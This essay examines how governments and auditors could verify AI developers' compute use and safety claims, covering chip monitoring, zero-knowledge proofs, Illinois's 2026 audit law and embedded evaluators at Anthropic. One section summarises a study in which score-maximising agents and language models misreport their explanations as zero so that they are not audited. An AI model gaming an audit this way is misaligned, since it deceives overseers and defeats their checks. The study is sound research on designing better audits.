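Sensors can help an auditor check whether the declared jobs account for the work a data centre's chips could have done. If the chips could have done 100 units of work in a month and the declared jobs explain only 90, the auditor asks about the other 10. But in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 3% margin of error could hide the work of 3,000 chips, which Baker and colleagues already count as large-scale. They therefore recommend sensors mainly for cases where a small amount of undeclared work does little harm.

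The technical layers would also take time and money. Making the chips trustworthy might mean replacing millions of them. Baker and colleagues put the price of 4 million H100s at $120 billion. By one estimate they cite, Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-centre chips in 2023. Taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, but precise measurement might take one device per chip. One per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

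Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner. Large projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. A government could still give a forbidden project to a small, carefully vetted group, and as AI takes over more of the engineering, fewer people need to know about it. Witnesses also back up the technical layers, because whoever tampers with the chips or fakes the readings can reveal it.

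Intelligence agencies are the least neutral auditors in the table, but their bias could be useful. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country without strong intelligence agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. Neither would want to overlook a violation by the other, but each might want to invent one, so the country relying on them would still need evidence it could check for itself.

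Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and outlined a plausible answer to every method of cheating they identified. An outline is much weaker evidence than a system that has survived attack, and they say cheats could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Their paper had also not been peer reviewed.

### Monitoring without trusting the chips

Rival governments are unlikely to trust each other's chips, or any chip the other side could have altered. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system that does not require a chip both sides trust. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

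Network taps inside the data centre would record the traffic of the developer's machines and compute hashes of it. The inspecting government would receive only the hashes, while the developer would store the traffic. The government would later pick some of the hashes at random, and the developer would have to enter the matching data into a sealed group of computers in its own building. These computers would repeat the work, compare the results with the recorded traffic and release an answer in a format both sides had agreed beforehand.

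Each government supplies processors it trusts, and the two sets check each other's results. Both sides must be able to inspect the simple parts that control where data can go. These parts contain no digital logic, so it is much harder to hide a malicious function in them.

The design requires much less trust in the chips but more in the security of the building. Cankaya doubts that seals or tamper-resistant packaging alone could stop a capable government in the near future, so cameras, sensors or guards would have to watch the equipment all the time. Guards can take bribes or have loyalties of their own, so the developer's side might insist on teams of inspectors from different backgrounds who watch each other.

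Cankaya wants the equipment to use existing components, be ready within weeks or months, and cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. The paper includes no measurements of a working system. Cankaya asks specialists to point out mistakes in the draft and describes its account of possible attacks as underdeveloped.

The system is also meant to detect more than how much computation a developer uses in total. Cankaya thinks the total is not enough to know, because a government could use an approved model for a forbidden purpose, such as a covert influence campaign. Detecting that requires evidence about each piece of work the chips do, including running a finished model.

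Cankaya relies on the deterrence condition for the case without false alarms, and adds that a government that wants to stay in the treaty has to hide its cheating every time, because the auditor needs to catch it only once. But the government can build a copy of the monitoring system and practise on it in secret.

### Proofs that keep the training secret

Cankaya's sealed computers have to handle the developer's secrets to check them. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a developer could use one to prove that a training run stayed below a limit on computation without showing the data or the model's design.

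Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the added cost could fall to between 2% and 10% if the chips did the training in the normal way and the developer proved only a random sample of the calculations.

Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, its data and its starting weights. The auditor then picks some of the data at random. The developer runs one training step on it and proves that the step followed the published design. This ties the hashes to a real calculation.

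During training, the chips compute hashes of selected intermediate results at every step. Separate devices hash the traffic between machines, so a developer can't invent a consistent record of training that never took place. Once these hashes are fixed, the auditor names a step and some of the numbers in it. The developer repeats the step and produces a proof that those numbers match the hashes and the declared calculation. The auditor sees the proof but not the weights, the data or the design.

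If at least 1% of the numbers in a calculation are wrong, an auditor who tests 4,605 of them has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing the error. That probability applies only to a calculation the auditor has chosen to test. If a developer cheats in 2% of the steps, the auditor still has to test about 150 steps to have a 95% chance of picking one in which the developer cheated.

Each proof can also include a running total of computation. A developer that promised to stay below a limit could not produce a valid proof after exceeding it. This would make it possible to check compliance with the limit in a law like the European Union's, at least for declared runs.

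The estimated cost is $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run. Most of it comes from making the chips do their arithmetic in a fixed order, so that repeating a step gives exactly the same result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years, compared with six to ten years for purpose-built chips.

That timetable depends on solving 13 open problems. The riskiest concerns the step in training that calculates how to adjust the weights. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of this step for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips use. The proposed first test uses a model with a million weights, whereas the cost estimate is for one with 405 billion. If the test reveals a fundamental obstacle, the whole protocol will need a new design.

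Even a working version would cover only the initial phase of training, in a single data centre, for models that use all their weights for every word. Many leading models use only some of their weights for each word, and developers then train them further by rewarding good answers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe both techniques as increasingly important but leave them for future work. Their network devices also can't monitor traffic between chips inside the same machine.

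### Chips missing from the report

None of these checks on declared work can detect a forbidden model that a developer trains on chips it never reported. The share of bad segments in the declared logs is then zero, so raising the number of checks from 150 to 150,000 doesn't help.

A cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected, so Baker and colleagues judge a system by its weakest part. Suppose a developer gains 10 by cheating and loses 50 if caught, and the chance of being caught is 95% on declared chips and 10% on undeclared ones. Its expected loss is 47.5 on declared chips and 5 on undeclared ones, and only the second is smaller than the gain. The developer will therefore cheat on undeclared chips, even if the chance of being caught on declared ones rises to 99%.

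Checks on declared chips still help, because hiding a data centre is expensive. If it costs the developer 6, its gain from breaking the rule falls from 10 to 4, and a 10% chance of losing 50 is then enough to deter it. Without those checks, the developer could break the rule in its ordinary data centres and save the 6.

The most direct way to find undeclared compute is to track chips from the factory to the scrapyard. In 2023, Shavit counted fewer than two dozen factories that could make chips of the necessary quality. If inspectors record how many chips leave each factory and who buys them, they can visit a random sample to check that the chips are at their registered locations. The last registered holder has to explain any missing chips.

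Chips sold before the register begins are harder to trace. In 2023 Shavit estimated that hundreds of thousands had already been sold and warned that governments might be unable to locate many of them. The estimate covers all the chips a new register would have had to find at the time, not just hidden ones. Inspectors cannot expect to detect training runs small enough to be done entirely on chips that remain untraced.

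Auditors can also look for signs of large data centres in satellite images, company accounts, suppliers' records and public reports, and use them to decide which sites to visit. Baker and colleagues treat these sources as supplements, because a determined government could evade each of them. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might do better, since they can find a project even if its owner has spread the chips over many small sites. A cheat could also divide a forbidden run between declared and undeclared chips, so that each part looks too small to matter. To counter this, Baker and colleagues propose setting the threshold for each check at half the size that would cause concern.

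Manufacturers could instead build chips that stop working properly unless their licence is regularly renewed, which would make hidden chips nearly useless. But whoever issued the licences could then shut down another country's AI industry, so the auditor would also become the enforcer. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown.

### When audits follow the report

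An auditor with limited time may concentrate on whatever the developer reports as large or risky, which can reward the developer for making its runs look small. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem in the explanations language models give for their answers.

A model answers a question and then scores how much each part of the question influenced the answer, from 0 to 1. The auditor tests a score by changing the corresponding part of the question, usually three times, and counting how often the answer changes. The model loses points according to the square of the difference between its score and the fraction of times the answer changed. The auditor can't run enough audits to test every part, so it has to choose which ones to test.

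Suppose that changing any one part of a question alters the answer half the time. A model that honestly scores a part at 0.5 still loses about 0.08 points per audit on average, because three tests measure that rate only roughly. A model that falsely scores it at 0 loses about 0.33. But if the auditor audits parts with higher scores more often, a model that scores every part at 0 is never audited and loses no points.

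Zhang and colleagues used data from 4,000 answers to compute the best strategy for an ideal score-maximising agent. When audits followed the scores, the agent reported 63% of the influences truthfully and the other 37% as zero. When audits ignored the scores, all its reports were truthful. Reserving 10% of the audits for parts chosen without regard to the scores restored truthful reporting in about 98% of cases. A bonus for each influence reported led the agent to claim influences that didn't exist.

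Five language models behaved similarly when the researchers told them how many points each possible report would earn. They reported honestly much less often when they had to work out the best strategy from a description of the audit rule. A company with lawyers and accountants would probably behave more like the ideal agent.

The general lesson that some audits should not depend on what the developer says applies well to AI training runs, but the 10% figure does not. Even in the example where every part matters half the time, the formulas imply that honesty beats an all-zero report only if more than a quarter of the audits ignore the scores. An AI developer may also gain far more from a lie than a few points. If a run that looks harmless has only a 10% chance of being audited, and the detection rate is 0.8, the loss has to be 12.5 times the gain to deter cheating.

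The language-model auditor also has a complete list of the parts of the question, but a developer's report may omit a data centre, and a random draw from the report can't select one that it omits. To apply the lesson to undeclared compute, the auditor would have to draw from a list that the developer doesn't control, such as chip factories' sales records.

### What the auditor still decides

Random and automatic checks remove many chances for favouritism. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, the developer finalises its records before the auditor reveals the random number that selects which steps to test, so neither side can steer the choice. Automation also makes it easier to commit to audits. A network tap keeps recording after years of clean results, when a human inspector might start to skip visits.

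People still have to decide how to divide inspections among developers. By Shavit's formula, catching a run that uses 314 chips for a year takes seven inspections a year if the developer owns 1,000 chips, and 771 if it owns 100,000. An inspectorate that gave every developer the same number of inspections would look fair but would mainly deter small developers. Developers' chances of being caught would be much closer to equal if every chip had the same chance of being inspected.

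Someone also has to decide whether a failed check indicates cheating or a chip error. Chips sometimes make silent errors, about once every 10,000 to 100,000 hours of operation according to figures that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite. A large run lasting 10 million chip-hours would have about 100 to 1,000 of them. Each can look like a deliberate change, and a cheat could try to pass off real changes as errors.

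Suppose 1,000 of a run's million steps contain such an error, and a check always notices it. An honest developer then has a 14% chance of failing at least one of 150 checks. Requiring two failures before calling for a penalty lowers that chance to 1%. It also lowers the chance of catching a developer that cheats in 2% of steps, from 95% to 80%. Because the gap between the detection and false-alarm rates hardly changes, the stricter standard deters about as well while accusing far fewer honest developers. With 236 checks, the auditor could require two failures and still catch 95% of developers that cheat in 2% of steps, with a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

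A single failure can lead to further checks instead of a penalty. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive monitoring, a temporary halt to some of the chips, and a partial penalty. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on a procedure for deciding whether an anomaly came from technical error or malice. Without one, a cheat can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, and a hostile auditor can treat every malfunction as a violation. Writing the procedure before anyone knows whom it will hurt is probably the best protection against both kinds of bias. Some anomalies may never be clearly explained, so the agreement also needs a rule for those.

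The question of adverse inference comes up again when an auditor is refused access. Shavit regards a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in financial audits. Baker and colleagues mention that refusal could instead be made a violation in itself. A neutral auditor could then report the refusal simply as a fact, much as the IAEA can report that it cannot verify a state's material.

An honest developer may still have good reasons to refuse an audit, above all the fear that an inspector will steal its weights or data. With sealed computers and zero-knowledge proofs, an audit could reveal only whether the developer complied. If developers trust these protections, fewer honest ones will refuse, and a refusal will become stronger evidence of cheating.

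## The Illinois audit law for large AI developers

A government can order audits of AI developers without waiting for tamper-proof chips or zero-knowledge proofs. Illinois did so on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires yearly outside audits starting in 2028. California and New York already had similar laws, but Illinois was the first state to require such audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

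The neutrality at issue here is having no stake in the finding. Illinois tries to secure it through rules on independence.

### Who has to report, and what

The Act covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material changes to a model. This threshold is ten times the European Union's. If a chip like the H100 does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 29,000 of them would take about 100 days to reach the threshold. Only large developers need an audit, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

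Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a short report when it releases a new frontier model, covering details such as its release date and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights that leads to someone being hurt, and a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury.

Large developers have further duties, most of which concern catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. From 2028, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks. It must summarise its risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another schedule it agrees with the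 state, it must report on risks from models it uses internally. From 2027, it must file a yearly statement naming its owners, offices and contacts.

None of these documents has to state how much computing power a model took to train.

### What the auditor examines

The yearly audit covers compliance with section 10 of the Act, which contains the duties on frameworks, model reports and internal risk summaries and bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the duties to report incidents, file the yearly statement and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections. An auditor would still look at how a developer handles incidents, because the framework has to cover that. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the audit more broadly than the Act does, as a check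 on compliance with the whole Act.

The auditor reports whether the developer "has substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough power. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't define internal controls any further. The Act also doesn't require the auditor to test a model.

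A developer writes the framework that the auditor will hold it to. If it promises to test every model for its ability to help with biological weapons and then skips a test, it has broken the law, but a violation is much harder to find if it promised only to consider appropriate tests. The audit therefore makes promises more reliable but also gives developers a reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets that incentive, since customers and journalists can compare them.

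### Training compute

The Act's coverage depends on training compute, but the Act doesn't require anyone to verify that figure. Suppose a company with revenue of $600 million uses 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train its first big model but counts only 0.9 × 10²⁶. It then publishes no framework and hires no auditor, so no audit can catch the understatement. In the deterrence condition, the audit rate a is zero for exactly the developers that understate their compute this way. An employee might still report the company, or outsiders might notice how many chips it had bought.

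The definition of a frontier model may also be ambiguous. It includes the original training run and later changes to the model, but it doesn't mention the computing a developer uses to generate training data with another model.

The gap matters less for the best-known developers, whose models are plainly above the threshold. But they might not apply the framework to every model it should cover, including those they use only internally. An auditor can demand "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, and a careful one would ask for records of how the company used its chips. The Act doesn't require auditors to ask for these records, though, and they would come from the developer itself.

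The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act, could partly close the gap by requiring compute figures in the yearly statement, since it decides what else the statement must contain. Failing to correct false information in the statement costs a developer $1,000 a day. But a developer that denied being covered wouldn't file a statement, and the agency would still need a way to check the figures other developers reported.

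### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's results. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Its report must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

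These rules remove the most obvious financial stakes, such as shares in the developer or a bonus for a clean report, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client and would keep that client for four more years after a clean report. If a bad report cuts the chance of keeping the client to one half, reporting honestly costs the auditor $400,000 in expected profit, even though no payment depended on the result. In Gujarat, plants chose and paid their own auditors, who reported readings that made the plants look far cleaner than they were.

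The Illinois Act doesn't limit how long a firm can audit the same developer or make auditors renew a certificate, though even Gujarat's old system did both for plant auditors. It also sets no waiting period before an auditor's staff can take jobs with the developer, and it lets an audit firm sell the developer other services. The Act creates no equivalent of the PCAOB, which inspects the work of auditors of company accounts.

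Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack auditing experience or independence. A shortage would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. But it would leave each auditor with few clients and more to lose from offending one. For example, an auditor with five clients that pay equal fees would lose 20% of its revenue if one left.

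*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats separating who pays from who evaluates as part of financial independence, and considers how to collect and distribute the money. Illinois already has a way to collect it, since large developers must share the cost of administering the Act. If legislators allowed the agency to add auditors' fees to that charge and assign the auditors itself, developers would still pay but would no longer influence who got the work.

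### What the state can read

An auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. To protect its secrets, the developer can make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are reasonable where a leak could expose a model's weights, but they make the audit harder to check afterwards, because an auditor without notes or copies may be unable to show how it reached its conclusion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a developer with too much control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine the evaluator's independence.

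The developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself and can remove whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It generally has to describe what kind of material it removed and why. The agency and the state's Attorney General get the redacted copy. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may apply the same redactions.

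Legislators had considered giving the state much more information. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) of 11 May, the agency and the Attorney General could have obtained the report with only the redactions that federal law required. Audits would have begun in 2027, and the auditor would have listed every instance of noncompliance. A second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed eight days later, moved the start to 2028, required the auditor to list only material deviations, and allowed the developer's own redactions, which took away most of the state's right to read the report. It also added the rules on financial interests, fees and competence, making the auditor more independent.

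The final Act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently expected the state to get some of them. A developer might hand one over voluntarily, or the Attorney General might obtain one in a lawsuit. But the Attorney General needs grounds to sue, and those grounds may be in the redacted passages. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward, which at least preserves the evidence.

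Section 10 bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, so a developer can't lawfully conceal a bad finding with a false summary. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor that disagrees with the summary has no duty to alert the state.

### What a violation can cost

A large developer that admits it is covered is audited every year, so the audit rate is 1 and deterrence depends on the audit's accuracy and the penalties. The Act caps the fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the amount depends on the violation's severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the fine.

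The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, so the fine alone would deter one only if the developer stood to gain no more than that. This holds even if the auditor catches every violation and never raises a false alarm, and the Attorney General always wins the maximum. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, or about 18 hours of sales. A company with revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in 26 minutes. If the auditor catches 80% of violations and the Attorney General wins the maximum for half of those, the expected fine falls to $400,000.

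The fine for skipping a first audit could also be no more than the audit itself would cost. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate very roughly that a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more. Skipping the next audit could bring a $3 million fine, so any saving wouldn't last.

A developer that breaches several duties could owe more. If a court treated five breaches as one first violation and four later ones, the maximum would be $13 million. The Act does not specify how to count a breach that lasts for months.

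Other losses could be much larger. Suppose a developer gains $10 million by releasing a model before finishing the tests it promised, and the auditor would catch this 80% of the time with no false alarms. To deter the developer, the total loss after a finding has to be at least $12.5 million. If the fine is $1 million, other losses have to make up the remaining $11.5 million.

Losing one big customer over an audit finding might be enough to deter a developer. Brundage and colleagues expect businesses, insurers and government buyers to rely on audits when they decide which AI systems to use or cover. The conduct described in a finding may also break the laws of California and New York, which each allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Illinois Act gives private citizens no right to sue under it, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact, and someone harmed by a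 model could try to use a published finding as evidence.

All these losses depend on outsiders learning what went wrong. A redacted report that finds substantial compliance and describes a few deviations in general terms would probably do a developer little harm. Customers may also stay with a developer after a bad report if its rivals' models are worse. Nobody can say how strongly the market will react until the first audits appear, so it is uncertain whether the law deters violations that would gain a developer much more than the fines.

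The audits could still improve compliance among developers that break the rules through carelessness. These developers aren't weighing gains against penalties, so they may comply once an auditor points out a missing procedure.

### How thorough an audit could be

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, each relying less on the developer's word than the last. An auditor at the first level spends a few weeks on one system and largely trusts what the company says. An auditor at the second spends months examining records, interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's tests. The third level involves years of continuous access to all the company's activities. The fourth is meant to catch a company determined to deceive, using unannounced inspections and checks on the chips.

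Audits at the first two levels can't detect an undisclosed training run. A third-level audit could find most major ones if the auditor had adequate records of how the company used its chips, and a fourth-level audit could find even fairly small ones. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be ready by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They recommended the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

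The Illinois law doesn't specify a level. Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but according to Brundage and colleagues, there are no universally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. The first auditors will therefore have a lot of freedom to decide what the law requires, and developers will choose those auditors.

| | Illinois | Brundage and colleagues |
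|---|---|---|
| Paying the auditor | The developer pays, but not according to the result | Move away from payment by the audited company, and require this at the third level |
| Other ties | No financial interest on either side; staff disclose conflicts | Also waiting periods between jobs, and limits on consulting and on reliance on one client |
| Use of chips | No required check | Records at the second level, and full accounting at the third |
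| Refused access | No specific rule | Adverse inference if the company has no adequate reason |
| Full report | The developer keeps it | The company's board and executives receive it, and in some cases regulators |
| Checks on auditors | No dedicated body | A body modelled on the PCAOB |

Some of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work from stricter audit rules. That is a reason for some caution about how much auditing the group recommends. But several of the group's proposals, including limits on consulting and on dependence on one client, would restrict auditors' income.

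AEF-1, described as the first set of standards for evaluating frontier AI, is closer to the Illinois rules. It bars payment that depends on results and requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. It also supports evaluators' freedom to choose their methods and measures of success. The Illinois law doesn't expressly protect that freedom, so a developer could try to negotiate the methods when it hires the auditor.

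### California and the European Union

California legislators proposed two other approaches in 2025. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models whose developers volunteered. Certification would have given a developer some protection in lawsuits over harm. The bill offered a reward for passing an audit instead of a fine for failing one, and avoiding a large lawsuit could be worth far more than $1 million. A more valuable certificate gives developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier, so the scheme would need an attorney general willing to withdraw such a certifier's designation.

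AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct. An auditor in Illinois may damage its reputation by clearing a developer too easily, but it can't lose its registration because Illinois doesn't require one.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator. An evaluator may discover dangers that the developer's paperwork missed, while an Illinois auditor doesn't have to look for them. The code calls for giving evaluators appropriate access but doesn't clarify what that means in practice, so developers have room to bargain here too.

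The EU's AI Act sets much heavier penalties. Developers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, or 600 times the Illinois cap for a first violation.

### The case for a state law, and federal alternatives

At the signing, Pritzker argued that Congress and the president should enact similar legislation but had been unwilling to. Without rules, he said, a handful of companies could evade accountability and push the costs onto ordinary people (Capitol News Illinois). Mary Edly-Allen, the bill's Senate sponsor, said the law put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

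The Illinois, California and New York laws are so similar that DLA Piper see them as arguably an emerging national standard, and Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programmes to need only modest changes apart from the audit. The common objection that state AI laws leave companies with fifty sets of rules is therefore weaker here than for most state laws, though Levi and colleagues do describe the Act as part of an emerging patchwork. The audit adds a real cost, but $1 million is small for a company with revenue of more than $500 million. A more serious worry is that the audit could become a formality that reassures the public without finding much, a danger that Brundage and colleagues raise about AI auditing in general.

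Illinois also lets a developer comply with a federal law or guidance document instead, if the agency designates it as equivalent. Breaking the federal standard then counts as breaking the Illinois one. The federal standard must include independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent, a condition that the amendment of 11 May lacked. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models, but a voluntary review without audits wouldn't meet the Illinois condition.

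This route leaves the choice with Illinois, but Congress could pass a law that overrides state rules, including the Act. A bipartisan discussion draft from two members of Congress would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. DLA Piper reports that Virginia has also told its officials to study a system of this kind. Under the federal draft, developers would still hire their own auditors, but an auditor that cleared them too easily could lose its licence. To make that threat credible, the licensing body would need to read the full audit reports and repeat some of the auditors' work.

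## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The Illinois audits start in 2028. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the makers of Claude and ChatGPT, promised an earlier and more intrusive check. They would let outsiders, called embedded evaluators, work inside the company with access like an employee's and publish their findings. No law required this, so each company picks its own evaluators and negotiates what they may see. Critics doubt that evaluators can be free of any stake in the finding if the company pays them, or start from a neutral belief if they have friends there.

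### From the pledge to the first contract

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the pledge on 12 September in an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised similar access. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

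On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that its staff will attack the models to expose flaws, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly but says the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", which would be closer to Gujarat's central fund.

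The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Under the letter's minimum conditions, leading AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and the evaluator should accept no reward that depends on its findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose sales unrelated to evaluation if it reports an unwelcome finding.

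On 29 September President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories. The voluntary accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". It does not specify who pays, how much the evaluator sees or who receives the results, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A company could plausibly claim to honour the accord by hiring a firm for one narrow test.

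Meanwhile, the companies and the evaluators were arguing about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it redacted only confidential information and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

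### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) access similar to an employee's. METR is a Californian non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

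METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes how the tiers differ.

| Tier | Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | None named | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
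| Third | METR | Roughly an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights afterwards. Anthropic's other new partnerships, including the one with Accenture, also begin with narrower access and publication rights. Anthropic sensibly uses this period to check that an evaluator can keep secrets and has the necessary skills. But an evaluator that hopes for broader rights has a reason not to annoy the company that grants them.

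Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, meaning their internal design. Clubic explains that Anthropic worries evaluators could leak the architecture because they may also work for its competitors, though Anthropic generally tries to share this information when the stakes justify it.

That list does not include details of training and computing power. Anthropic names them as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and says it instead gives evaluators deep access to its information. METR should therefore be able to see how much computing a training run used, a figure the Illinois law doesn't require anyone to verify. But METR would see it in Anthropic's own records, and showing that those records are complete would require technical checks on the chips.

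Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require METR to redact passages in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what the passage contained. In return, METR accepts binding confidentiality terms, and even its researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

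### What readers can infer from a redaction

Suppose an evaluator makes 100 important findings, of which 20 are unfavourable to the company. The company redacts all 20, along with 30 harmless ones that contain real trade secrets. If the report doesn't show that anything was cut, readers see 50 findings, none of them unfavourable. If the report marks each cut, readers who know how the company behaves can infer that 40% of the hidden findings are unfavourable.

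METR's right to object lets readers infer more. Suppose the evaluator objects to 15 of the 20 unfavourable redactions and to none of the harmless ones. Readers then know that those 15 redactions probably hide something bad. Only five of the other 35, about 14%, hide something bad, so readers also have less reason to suspect the company's legitimate redactions. This is a weaker form of adverse inference than in the unravelling argument, because readers still don't know how bad the hidden findings are. It also requires an evaluator willing to object to the company that gave it access.

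An earlier METR project shows how redactions can work in practice. From mid-August to late October, METR studied internal data and interviewed employees to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says this work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

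Anthropic had broader powers over this project because it could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on the missing evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

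METR published unwelcome conclusions despite the redactions. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

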